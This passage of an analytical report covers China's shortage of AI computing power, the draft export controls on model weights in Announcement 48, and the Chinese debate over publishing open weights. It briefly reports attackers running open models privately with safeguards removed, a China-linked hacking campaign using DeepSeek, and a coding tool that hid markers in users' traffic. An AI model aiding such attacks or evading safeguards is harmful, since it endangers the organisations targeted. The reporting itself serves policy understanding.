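The government also makes domestic chips cheaper to use. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. The discount matters because these chips use more power than Nvidia's for the same work. Cities issue vouchers that pay part of a company's bill for renting computing power, and Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of them in July 2025. The national AI fund and the provincial funds described earlier invest in both chip designers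 and laboratories.

Huawei is the main beneficiary, but in May 2025 BIS warned that using its Ascend chips "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A Chinese company with business in the United States could therefore face legal trouble there for following Beijing's advice.

Other Chinese chip designers depend on foreign factories. The November rule gives manufacturers fewer ways to show that an advanced chip designed in China is not a restricted data-centre chip. TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea have begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report that ChinaTalk cites. Some of those chips are for phones and will probably get approval. If the others do not, Beijing will have fewer alternatives to offer the laboratories it is steering away from Nvidia.

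### Idle data centres and the national network

China has been short of good chips while many of its data centres stood idle. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80 percent of newly built computing capacity was unused, and Reuters later put typical utilisation at 20 to 30 percent. These figures are more than a year old and come from industry sources, but they are consistent with RAND's finding that officials had allocated AI chips wastefully.

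Local officials wanted an AI project to show their superiors, and some investors were more interested in cheap land and power than in running a computing business. They built many small centres in western provinces, far from most users, and fitted them with a mixture of chips. A laboratory training a large model needs thousands of identical chips with very fast connections between them, and can't easily use 300 chips in each of 20 cities instead.

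The national computing network is meant to find customers for this capacity. The industry ministry has been working with the state telecom companies to connect public data centres and sell their spare computing power through a common platform. Standardised connections are due by 2028. The network suits jobs that engineers can split up, such as answering users' questions or running a small model for a hospital. It is less useful for training a flagship model, because distance slows the constant exchange of results between chips. The new cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made processors is closer to what a frontier laboratory needs, if the software works well enough.

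### Who gains from scarcity

Until November 2026, the shortage of computing power mainly led companies to rent it in Johor. The large groups had the money to do so, and neither government stopped them. Without that option, a shortage could tie laboratories more closely to the state. Officials influence imports, subsidise domestic chips and oversee public data centres, so a company that cannot get computing power elsewhere has to ask them for it.

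The laboratories moved their computing abroad but stayed in China. ByteDance can run a model in Malaysia, but its managers, engineers and most of its users remain in China, where regulators can still summon it, fine it or deny it approval. Beijing is also looking at the servers themselves, and Announcement 48 proposes export controls that cover them.

The November rule makes this arrangement harder to keep. Because the rule applies based on a company's ultimate parent, a Chinese laboratory gains nothing by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore. To escape the rule, it would have to stop being Chinese altogether, and Beijing's treatment of Manus suggests that the Chinese government would not allow that. If Washington enforces the rule, laboratories will have to bring more of their work back to China, and Chinese officials will have more to bargain with.

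However, Alibaba and Tencent may be the first to benefit. They own large data centres in China, rent out computing power and hold shares in several of the start-ups that need it. Moonshot, for example, could ask either of them for computing power before asking a ministry. Officials could take over the rationing, but the chips they can most easily promise are domestic, and a laboratory that accepts them may fall further behind.

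## The proposed export controls on model weights

China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on the country's most advanced AI models on 16 October 2026, a month before Washington restricted rented chips. The proposal, Announcement 48, would require developers to get a licence before sending the weights of a very large model abroad, although officials would grant it automatically for open-source releases. The proposal was still a draft in the latest reports, from early December, but companies have had to register such exports since the day it appeared.

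### From TikTok's algorithm to model weights

Since 2001 the ministries have regularly revised a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. According to ChinaTalk (2026), in recent years they have mostly used it for fields where other countries depend on China, such as rare earths, magnets and battery materials.

In August 2020, Chinese officials added technology for personalized content recommendations to the country's export control list. The US government was then pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and the app's recommendation algorithm was a large part of its value. ByteDance could keep running TikTok abroad, but it now needed Beijing's permission to include the algorithm in a sale.

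The move from algorithms to weights began with private meetings in mid-2026, when the commerce ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, among others. 聯合新聞網's *中美AI角力 美科企連署呼籲推動開放權重AI模型的發展*, which draws on Bloomberg and a Hong Kong newspaper and relies on unnamed sources, reports that in late July officials wanted to stop Western companies from buying advanced technology and start-ups, and were considering limits on moving important training data abroad. They also planned to prevent foreigners from downloading model weights while still letting them use Chinese models through the cloud.

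The draft published in October included most of these ideas but did not include the block on downloads. In a Q&A that IT之家 reprints in full, the commerce ministry says it listened to the main companies before publishing the draft. Companies that rely on open models to win foreign users may have changed officials' minds, or the sources in July may have described only one of several options. Xi had endorsed open source in Shanghai on 17 July, which would have made a general block awkward to defend.

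### The draft list

In Announcement 48, the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry jointly propose 40 additions to the catalogue. Twenty-three concern AI, and the others concern medicine and solar power. Of the AI technologies, six would face an export ban and 17 would need a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The table groups them by subject and follows the English summary in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) by the international law firm Akin.

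| Subject | Proposed ban | Proposed licence requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on core data | Models trained on important data; core technology of models that meet any one of three tests |
| AI agents | High-performance agents for defence, core government systems and other highly sensitive settings | Planning, tool use and cooperation between agents, above set levels of performance |
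| Hacking | Programs that write malicious code and change it to avoid detection, if they could attack critical systems | AI that helps to find software flaws |
| Content and language | Certain systems for verifying AI-generated content, used to manage risks from cross-border data transfers | Highly accurate detectors of AI-generated content; hiding data in video and images; voice identification; translation of Chinese and minority languages |
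| Chips and clusters | None | Some designs for AI and memory chips; technology for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |

Most entries have numerical thresholds, so the controls would usually not cover an ordinary chatbot or translation app. For agents, the thresholds concern how long a chain of tasks the software can complete and how often it succeeds. The controls also do not cover products that companies make with a listed technology.

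The ministries took comments until 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the additions as proposed. It refers to the comment period in the present tense, so the firm's lawyers may have finished it some weeks earlier. There were no reports of a final catalogue by then.

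The commerce ministry announced other export controls on 30 November, but they concern walking robots. IT之家's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026) reprints the notice, which takes effect on 29 December and covers, among other things, systems for training models designed specially for such robots. The notice falls under separate rules for goods with both civilian and military uses, so a robotics company could need a licence for its training software even if the ministries never adopt the AI list.

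### The registration duty

Registration is the part of Announcement 48 that companies already have to obey. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting one of the 40 technologies must first register on the commerce ministry's online platform. This includes exports that had started but were not complete on 16 October. There are four cases:

- transferring ownership of the technology to someone abroad, for instance by selling the intellectual property
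- allowing someone abroad to use technology from China, for instance under a licence
- making a foreign entity the owner or actual controller of technology in China, as could happen in a sale like that of Manus
- any other case that the ministry specifies

The company names the recipient and the country, describes the technology and its intended use, and estimates the value of the deal. It has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue in which the ministry demanded registration while still taking comments. It thinks officials want the data to help them decide what to license.

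Registering is different from getting a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat the draft bans and licence requirements as law, but also not to ignore registration because those other rules are still drafts. In principle, a company could still register and then export a technology from the proposed banned list, unless the current catalogue or another law forbids it. The ministry would at least know about the export in advance.

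The first registrations seem to have gone quickly. On 22 October, six days after the duty to register began, a social media account run by the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and licensing abroad, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. State media had an interest in showing that the system worked, and two companies are a small sample, but the report suggests that officials expect companies to register open releases as well as private deals.

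### Three tests for a large model

The licence requirement for large models covers their "core technology". This includes the weights, important intermediate versions saved during training, the underlying source code, the design of the model, and methods for making training and use more efficient. A model falls under the requirement if it meets any one of these tests:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it.
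- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It is at a "global leading" level, which the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten.

ChinaTalk traces the computing threshold to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and notes that California uses it too. The commerce ministry says only that it consulted common international practice. Epoch AI estimates that, as of 20 October, no published Chinese model had reached the threshold. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

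The size test is much easier to meet. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, for example, is an Alibaba model with 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at any step. The rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter and token gives the amount of text Alibaba would need to reach the computing threshold:

10²⁶ ≈ 6 × 95 billion × training tokens

training tokens ≈ 175 trillion

DeepSeek trained V3 on less than a tenth of that. If Alibaba used 30 trillion tokens, which is only an assumption, training took about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or a sixth of the threshold. The model would still need a licence, because it has 400 billion more parameters than the size test requires.

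The two tests give such different results because most large Chinese models use only a small part of their network at a time. A model that used all 2.4 trillion parameters at every step would reach 10²⁶ FLOP after training on about 7 trillion tokens. Chinese laboratories avoid such designs partly because they are short of chips. At the speed assumed in the previous section, 10,000 H100s would take more than nine months to perform 10²⁶ operations.

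ChinaTalk, again using Epoch AI's data, counted four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters in October: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max have since joined them. DeepSeek and Z.ai had no model that large, though ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed 2 trillion parameters.

A developer could avoid the size test by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters. If 150 billion of them were active and the model were trained on 30 trillion tokens, training would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would avoid the computing test as well. The model could be nearly as capable as a slightly larger one. The ranking test might still apply to it, but that test is by far the vaguest.

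Under the draft, a model can count as top ten in a ranking by any of the main Chinese or foreign testing organisations, or by a large industrial platform. The ranking can be based on overall performance, a special skill, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or something else. The draft names no official ranking, and existing rankings often differ. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 13th on Agent Arena in November but could be in the top ten on a coding test. A cheap, fairly weak model could also qualify if enough people used it.

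The ranking applies at the time of export, according to Akin. A company's licensing requirement could therefore change between signing a contract in March and delivering the weights in June. If its model is 12th in March and a rival withdraws two better ones before June, the model rises to 10th and the company needs a licence it had not planned for. More often, new models would push old ones down the list, so a company with a model in ninth place might avoid needing a licence by waiting a few weeks.

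### Core data and important data

The entries for models trained on sensitive data are separate from the three tests. China's Data Security Law of 2021 sets out two classes of protected data. Core data concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important parts of people's livelihoods and major public interests. Important data is broader and less sensitive, and authorities identify it by sector and region.

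The draft bans exports only of models trained on core data. Models trained on important data need an export licence, with two exceptions. Some press reports have blurred this distinction. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), for example, describes a ban on models trained with "national key sensitive data".

One exception applies if the important data is lawfully available to the public. The other applies if the important data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the data used and has not substantially improved the model's ability to help develop core technologies in the field concerned. The developer must also take the necessary security measures and make sure that the model does not reproduce the data in its answers.

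If officials count by tokens, a company training on 30 trillion tokens could stay within the 0.1 percent threshold while including 30 billion tokens of important data, or roughly 200,000 long books. The other conditions therefore matter more than the percentage, and they are harder to check. An engineer can count tokens, but would struggle to prove that a particular set of geological surveys had made no substantial difference to what a model can do.

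These entries could affect companies far from the frontier. Suppose a power company trains a model with 7 billion parameters on important data about the electricity grid and wants to deliver the weights to a customer in Indonesia. The company would need a licence unless one of the exceptions applied, even though the model appears in no top ten and the grid data itself stays in China. The exceptions remove only the requirement connected with important data, so a model of 2.4 trillion parameters would still need a licence because of its size.

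### One model, four routes abroad

How the proposed controls treat a large model depends mainly on whether the technology itself leaves China. Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, used no core or important data, and kept the weights private. The company could offer the model to foreigners in four ways.

| Route | What leaves China | Under the draft catalogue | Under the present registration duty |
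|---|---|---|---|
| API access from servers in China | Only the model's answers | No export licence | Probably nothing to register |
| Publishing the weights | A copy for anyone who wants one | Automatic licence | Register before release |
| Licensing a foreign cloud company to run the model | A copy for that company | Full licence, with a review | Register before delivery |
| Running the model on the company's own servers abroad | A copy that the company keeps | Automatic licence | Probably register |

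The ministry's spokesperson said that offering a restricted model through an API, an app, a website or online software would fall outside the controls on large-model technology, Xinhua reports. Jincheng Tongda & Neal add that a company still has to consider any technical documents or model files it provides with the service. The spokesperson was answering a question about the period after the final catalogue takes effect, so it is slightly less certain how the registration duty treats such access. The spokesperson gave no such assurance for models trained on core data, whose export the ministries propose to ban.

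Publishing the weights counts as an export, but the licence would be automatic. The ministry calls the process *ji bao ji chu* (即报即出), meaning that the export can go ahead as soon as the company reports it. Once the weights are public, the controls no longer apply to them. This exemption covers only technology already in the public domain, so the company still needs a licence for the first upload.

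If Moonshot published only a model's weights and later sent its private training code to an office in Singapore, the exemption for the weights would not cover the code. The commercial limits in its licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro might also keep that model from qualifying, because many software developers would not call such a licence open source, and neither the notice nor the ministry's answers define the term.

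Licensing the model to a foreign cloud company is the hardest route, because none of the shortcuts the ministry mentioned seems to cover it. The Hangzhou company would keep its intellectual property, but the foreign company would still receive the weights and be able to run them. If the weights were already public, the foreign company could download them under their published licence. The full review would therefore mainly affect private models such as Qwen4-Max. Alibaba could sell access to that model from China without an export licence, but would need one to let a foreign cloud company host the weights.

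Companies often put copies of a model near foreign users so that it responds faster. Moving a restricted model to the company's own servers abroad would count as an export even if nobody else could use the weights. The ministry regards the risk as fairly easy to control and would grant an automatic licence. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form has a space for exports without a contract, which may be intended for open releases and for sharing code within a corporate group.

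The proposal is less clear about rented servers. The ministry's examples of low-risk cases are a company's "own cloud" abroad and computing centres that Chinese companies build and operate, but much of the computing power that Chinese companies use in Johor belongs to someone else. The ministry left room for similar cases, so rented servers might qualify, but a company such as ByteDance would want written confirmation before moving a restricted model. Training the model abroad might not avoid the rules either, because the engineers would probably have to send controlled code or designs out of China first.

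The ministry also exempts "lightweight" models that run on a customer's own device, but the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal points out that officials have not defined the term precisely. A small model for a phone would presumably qualify, but a compressed version of the full model that fits in a customer's server room and is still very capable might not. The firm advises companies against relying on the label.

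### The ministry's reasons

The commerce ministry gives safety as its first reason for the controls. Hackers could use some of the technologies to attack critical infrastructure, defence companies and core government systems. The ministry's spokesperson also warned that the technologies could reach "non-state actors or malicious entities", in the words of Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The ministry connects the controls with Xi's aim of keeping AI under human control. It also says that other major economies control similar technologies, and that the revision is routine and not aimed at any country.

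These reasons fit the proposed ban on AI that writes malicious code, but they are less convincing for the large-model tests, which measure size, computation and rank. A model could even fall under the controls because it ranks among the ten safest in the world. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced, by which point a model has less commercial value but may still be dangerous.

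ChinaTalk sees the draft's controls on large models, chips and clusters mainly as protection for Chinese companies' intellectual property, and those on hacking, training data and minority languages mainly as protection for the state. It adds that Xi does not separate the two, since he told officials in 2020 that protecting intellectual property was a matter of national security.

The commercial explanation also makes better sense of the four routes. The controls would require review of a sale to one known customer but automatically let a company give a very large model's weights to the whole world. This difference is easier to understand if the aim is to stop foreign companies from quietly acquiring Chinese know-how, because a private deal can include training code and expert help, while an open release usually includes little more than the weights. It would be strange if the weights themselves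 were the danger. Open releases also win users and goodwill for China, which the leadership wants.

The ministry also has a diplomatic purpose. It promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China has promoted, when they need the technology for training, sharing or making rules together. Joining might therefore make it easier for a country to get a Chinese model and help with running it.

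### How companies and lawyers have responded

The Chinese analysts and industry experts consulted by Global Times supported the draft. They said China now exports technology as well as importing it and must keep its core technologies from leaking abroad. They did not expect the changes to obstruct international exchange. Global Times is a party newspaper, so it is unlikely to give much space to objections.

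The law firms' articles are more useful as a guide to companies' concerns, because lawyers write them for clients with deals to complete. Akin says that the list of technologies and the kinds of activity that companies must register are both unsettled, and that the ministry has not released all the details of the easier procedures. Greenberg Traurig's *China's Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) describes the main problem as working out which rights a Chinese company could lawfully deliver, and when. A company might sign a licence while only registration applies and still owe its customer updated weights after the final catalogue takes effect.

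Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises companies to check their existing contracts for pending deliveries. It also advises involving lawyers when engineers decide how to offer a product abroad, because the choice between an API and a local copy could now determine whether the company needs a licence. This gives companies with private models another reason to keep them on servers in China, although doing so slows service for distant users and loses customers who refuse to send their data there.

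Developers of open models have a reason to publish before the final catalogue takes effect. As ChinaTalk points out, anything they release before then will already be in the public domain, so they would never need a licence for it. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, during the comment period. The timing fits this incentive, but Moonshot had also published its earlier models and was under commercial pressure to do so again.

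### Who would grant the licences

China's regulations on technology imports and exports already contain a procedure for licensing restricted technologies, under which the commerce ministry decides together with the science ministry. In practice, provincial commerce departments have handled applications since 2009. They examine the commercial side, while provincial science departments examine the technology.

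A company needs approval in two stages. It first applies for a letter of intent, which officials should grant or refuse within 30 working days. Until it has the letter, it may not hold substantive negotiations with the foreign customer. After signing the contract, it applies for the licence, and officials have another 15 working days to check the papers. This is a long time for a model that could fall out of the top ten within a few months, and it makes the automatic licence much more attractive.

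If the ministries keep this procedure for AI, officials in Zhejiang province would handle applications from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and those in Beijing would handle Moonshot's. These officials might be reluctant to refuse a leading local company, and they would have to rely on it for much of the evidence. Anyone can measure the size of a published model, but outsiders can only estimate how much computation went into training it, and a company that wanted to avoid a licence could understate it.

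The commerce ministry can monitor exports more closely through registration, because companies enter them directly on its national platform. It could also use the final rules to take decisions about the largest models away from the provinces. The CAC has no stated role in the procedure, although it knows more about the models from admitting them to the Chinese market.

The ministry currently has no established licensing requirement for the weights of large models. Once those weights are in the catalogue under an automatic licence, officials could probably end automatic approval for a particular kind of release without drafting a new list. A developer used to publishing on the day it filed would then have to wait for an answer.

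## The argument over open weights and foreign access

Under the commerce ministry's draft, companies such as Moonshot could keep publishing weights under an automatic licence, which officials could later revoke. Chinese executives and scholars who favour openness point to foreign users, trust and the shortage of chips, while those who favour limits worry about hackers, lost revenue and being unable to withdraw weights once they are published. Hardly any of them want every model open or every model closed, so they mostly argue about which models should be open.

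### What China gains from openness

Foreign developers have quickly adopted Chinese models. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones for the first time in 2025, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. Cheung and Wang also report that developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face. *Why China can't quit 'open' AI*, by Thorbecke, put Qwen's share of all open-model downloads above half in April 2026.

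Downloads are a rough measure of use, because a developer can download a file many times and never use it. Traffic is a closer measure. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many models. According to the law and security publication Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. The second figure leaves out less popular models, so the two are not strictly comparable, and neither includes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Thorbecke also cites a partner at the American venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, who estimated that, among start-ups that pitched to the firm and used open models, about 80 percent chose Chinese ones.

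Some governments have helped fund models built on Chinese ones. Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, received money from a national programme, and its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek's V3. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* adds that Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Qwen. Zhang Huibin, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, hopes that China will gain influence as well as customers. In a June article with Xu Lei, which Cheung and Wang translate in part, he argues that countries using Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them. The Japanese and Singaporean examples don't support him yet, because there is no sign that either country has adopted Chinese rules along with the weights.

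Trust is a large part of why foreign customers want the weights. Li Zixuan, who directs product and generative AI strategy at Zhipu, said in a 2025 interview that the company could not enter the American market without being open, because "people just don't accept your API". Zhipu's flagship was closed in 2024, but its managers changed their minds after seeing how famous DeepSeek's R1 had become. A customer who runs a model on its own computers does not have to send data to China, and the Chinese developer cannot cut off the customer's access. Another Lawfare article describes a company that investigated a hack with an open-weight model on its own servers. The investigation took hours instead of the usual days, and the sensitive data stayed in house.

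The evidence on talent is thinner. Thorbecke cites a former employee of GitHub, the American code-sharing site, who argues that open development trains people and helps explain why China produces about half of the world's AI researchers. Universities surely explain much of that, and nobody seems to have measured how many researchers joined a Chinese laboratory because it publishes its models. The benefit to start-ups is clearer. DeepSeek became world-famous with one open release, and Webster thinks this showed other founders how to attract investors and staff.

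Open models also put pressure on American companies' prices. Thorbecke asks how OpenAI could justify its $852 billion valuation that spring when Chinese rivals were giving away something nearly as good. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to a cheaper alternative. A Chinese company can also undercut American prices with a closed model, as Alibaba does with Qwen4-Max, but open weights push prices down further. Any company with enough chips can host an open model, so hosts compete until the price is close to the cost of computing. Companies that host Moonshot's model also compete with Moonshot, which explains why its licence requires the bigger hosts to sign a separate agreement.

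The shortage of chips may be the strongest reason. According to a text on GitHub that Cheung and Wang cite, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power. The Institute for Progress's estimate for the laboratories is close to that, at one-sixteenth (about 6 percent). The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion.

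Serving users takes up a lot of that scarce capacity. To read or write one token, a model performs about two operations for each active parameter, so for Kimi K3.1 Pro:

operations per token ≈ 2 × 104 billion ≈ 2.1 × 10¹¹

Suppose, for illustration, that foreign users sent and received a trillion tokens a day. Moonshot would need about 6,000 H100s to serve them at the efficiency assumed earlier for training, and more in practice, because chips usually run less efficiently when answering users. If the foreign users ran the model themselves, Moonshot could instead use those 6,000 chips to train a model of that size in about three months.

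Publishing weights also helps Chinese chipmakers, who can adapt their hardware and software to a popular model without asking its developer. Liang said domestic products were quickly eroding the advantage Nvidia gets from CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips. He also said it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's, so the benefit to chipmakers is more long-term than immediate.

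### What publication costs

The most basic objection is that a developer cannot take back published weights. If officials discovered a danger in Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot could delete the model's page on Hugging Face, but copies would remain on other people's servers. Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised this worry in May 2026 at a roundtable convened by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Once people have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor a regulator can trace them.

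Competitors can also study an open model's design, train their own models on its answers without anyone noticing, or build on it. The American coding company Cursor, previously valued at $29.3 billion, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 for part of its Composer 2. At the commerce ministry's meetings in mid-2026, Chinese officials discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law, according to a Reuters report that Cheung and Wang cite. An open release isn't theft, but it gives foreign rivals some of the same know-how for free.

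Attackers like open models because they can run them privately and remove the safeguards. In October 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes a campaign in which a China-linked group relied mainly on DeepSeek to target more than 200 organisations. CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers had been active inside nine of the organisations.

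The finding shows that Chinese models are useful to hackers, but it is weaker evidence against open weights in particular. A person directed the attacks, and the group's software could also work with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to its documentation. If DeepSeek had kept its weights private, the hackers might have used another model, though an API provider would have had a chance to notice them and close their accounts.

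A senior engineer at Zhipu gave Cheung and Wang a common reply to such worries. He said the best models are now so large that few people can run them at a scale that would threaten China, and that the one country that could, the United States, already has stronger ones. This argument is weaker for dangers that don't require running many copies of a model. A hacker may need only one, and a criminal group could rent the 18 or so H100s that can hold a compressed copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

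Others are more worried. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in Hong Kong in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would be strong enough to do real harm. Huang Li, a Chinese scholar with state research funding, wants a list of models that developers may not publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or find weaknesses in computer systems. Applied literally, the last condition would cover nearly every good coding model, because a model that can repair software can usually find its flaws.

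Open weights also pose a financial problem, because giving them away does not pay for training the next model and Chinese companies have already cut their API prices to very low levels. Zhipu and MiniMax also have public shareholders to satisfy. Li Zixuan said Zhipu should first "expand the cake" and then take a bite of it by selling API access and other services to people who came for the free model. It is hard to know whether this will bring in enough revenue, since training costs are rising and anyone who can host the model can take part of the sales.

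### What would make Beijing act

The government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 but did not. Webster asks what might lead officials to block a later model. He put forward several hypotheses in August 2026, after talking to Chinese and foreign specialists for a year.

Webster doubts the common guess that the party fears dissidents, who might use an uncensored model to get around its controls and organise a revolt. Whatever software dissidents use to write a message, they can reach many people in China only through platforms that check users' identities and watch what they post. Published Chinese models have some political restraint built into their weights, and running the best of them at full capacity can take hardware worth millions of dollars. Webster also argues that the party would be in danger with or without AI if discontent were wide enough to overwhelm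 the police.

Two of these points are weaker than they look. Users can retrain open weights to remove the political restraint, and a small model such as Qwen4-35B-A3B needs far less hardware than a flagship, so a dissident could run a fairly capable, uncensored model at home. But Webster's main point is about reaching an audience, which a private model does little to help with. Officials have also behaved much as he would expect. The rules on generative AI control public chatbots closely but do not specifically cover publishing weights, and the meetings in mid-2026 were about foreign access.

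Webster thinks it entirely possible that hacking could tip the balance if language models began to threaten Chinese interests. In August he thought this had not happened yet, partly because British and American government testers had found recent Chinese models well behind in offensive skills. FDD had already interpreted the commerce ministry's meetings as a sign of growing concern about cyber abilities. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego also expected such concern to grow. In an interview for *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen 2026), he said that as open models approached the most advanced American ones in cyber and biological risk, China might decide they were too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

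The hackers in CrowdStrike's October finding were linked to China, and their targets included foreign ministries and American companies that make chips and weapons. The finding embarrassed DeepSeek, but it was not quite the event Webster had in mind. An attack on a Chinese bank or power grid using a Chinese open model would worry Beijing much more.

Officials could also restrict open models to protect China's competitive position. Webster mentioned this motive in July in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, and it fits well with the tests of size and rank in the October draft. The draft also proposes to ban exports of AI that writes malicious code to attack critical systems, so officials are clearly concerned about hacking too. None of the ministry's published reasons concerns dissidents.

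In the same July piece, Webster named two signs of a change in policy. One was a laboratory switching from publishing its best models to releasing only closed ones. The other was evidence that open models contained limits required by the government. By November there were traces of both. Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max private, and Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their recent models, including Moonshot's open Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights in August.

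Ding and Anderson link the reductions to the draft export ban but do not report that anyone ordered them. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro within about two weeks of the draft. It could have changed its training or added safeguards in that time, but it seems more likely that the work began earlier, perhaps after the summer meetings. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, calls removing hacking material from the training data a good but imperfect balance of cost and effect. If officials agree with him, concern about hacking may lead to weaker open models before it leads to closed ones.

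### Losing access to American models

Much of the Chinese worry about hacking comes from an American model that few people in China can use. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit software flaws on its own, and offered it only to a small group of organisations. The Chinese edition of Global Times reported that month that people in the industry thought the model could find old flaws much faster than humans can, but would make attacks far easier in the wrong hands. The newspaper counted China among the countries that suffer the most cyberattacks.

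Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, made the most prominent response. Speaking in Beijing on 24 June, he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said China must have its own. He feared what he called one-way transparency, in which Americans can see the flaws in Chinese systems while Chinese defenders cannot. A company press text, Caijing's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业* (2026), describes the two products he presented. Tulongfeng looks for software flaws, and Yitianzhen automates defence.

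Zhou's claim that Tulongfeng already matched Mythos deserves some doubt. By the company's count, the tool had found 3,432 flaws, of which regulators had confirmed 105, or about 3 percent, although they may not have examined all the others. He also put the best Chinese models 20 to 30 percent behind the best Western ones, according to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*. His company tries to make up the difference with software agents that combine models with expert knowledge and records of known flaws. Zhou had a product to sell, but HotNews.ro's *China anunță că are un model AI*, which relays a Reuters report, describes his remarks as part of a wider unease in China.

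Zhou offered his tool first to Chinese operators of critical infrastructure and to makers of domestic chips and software, and did not propose to publish it. He cited as his example the alliance through which Anthropic shares Mythos with selected American organisations. The fear of depending on American models can therefore lead to a closed Chinese model.

Other Chinese scholars draw the opposite conclusion from the same fear. Zhang and Xu list three problems with relying on a foreign closed model: data leaves the country, nobody in China can inspect the system, and the owner can cut off service at any time. A closed Chinese model solves the first two, but its users can still lose access. A ministry, bank or army unit needs the weights to run a model offline and train it further on secret data. Despite his worries about recall, Gu Lingyun described open weights as digital infrastructure with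 implications for sovereignty.

In June Washington briefly ordered Anthropic to stop exporting its newest models, and Chinese readers saw how quickly access could end. Anthropic already barred users in China, but many programmers there reached its coding tool, Claude Code, through servers abroad. Around the end of June, developers found that the tool checked a user's time zone and network settings and put hidden markers in what it sent to Anthropic. An Anthropic employee said this was an experiment, begun in March, to stop unauthorised resellers and distillation, and that the company was removing it.

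Outlook Business' *Alibaba Bans Claude Code After Anthropic's 'Theft' Allegations* reports that Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude Code from 10 July and classed it as high-risk software. It told them to use its own tool, Qoder, instead. Only weeks earlier, Anthropic had accused Alibaba of copying Claude's abilities on a very large scale, in a letter seen by Reuters and described in AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says*. Alibaba thus had at least two reasons for the ban: it did not want a rival's software to observe its engineers, and further use of Claude could have supported the accusation. Nothing in these reports suggests that Chinese officials asked for the ban.

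### Alibaba's closed releases

Alibaba became known in AI for its open models, and its gradual move away from them is the best test of whether companies are closing their models to make money or because of the state. The table lists its releases alongside those of its competitors and the government's actions.

| Date | Event | Weights of the model |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Alibaba releases Qwen3-Max | Private |
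| April 2026 | Alibaba releases what Thorbecke counts as its third closed model | Private |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek releases V4 | Published |
| 7 July 2026 | Reuters reports the commerce ministry's meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai | |
| August 2026 | Z.ai releases GLM-5.3 | Published |
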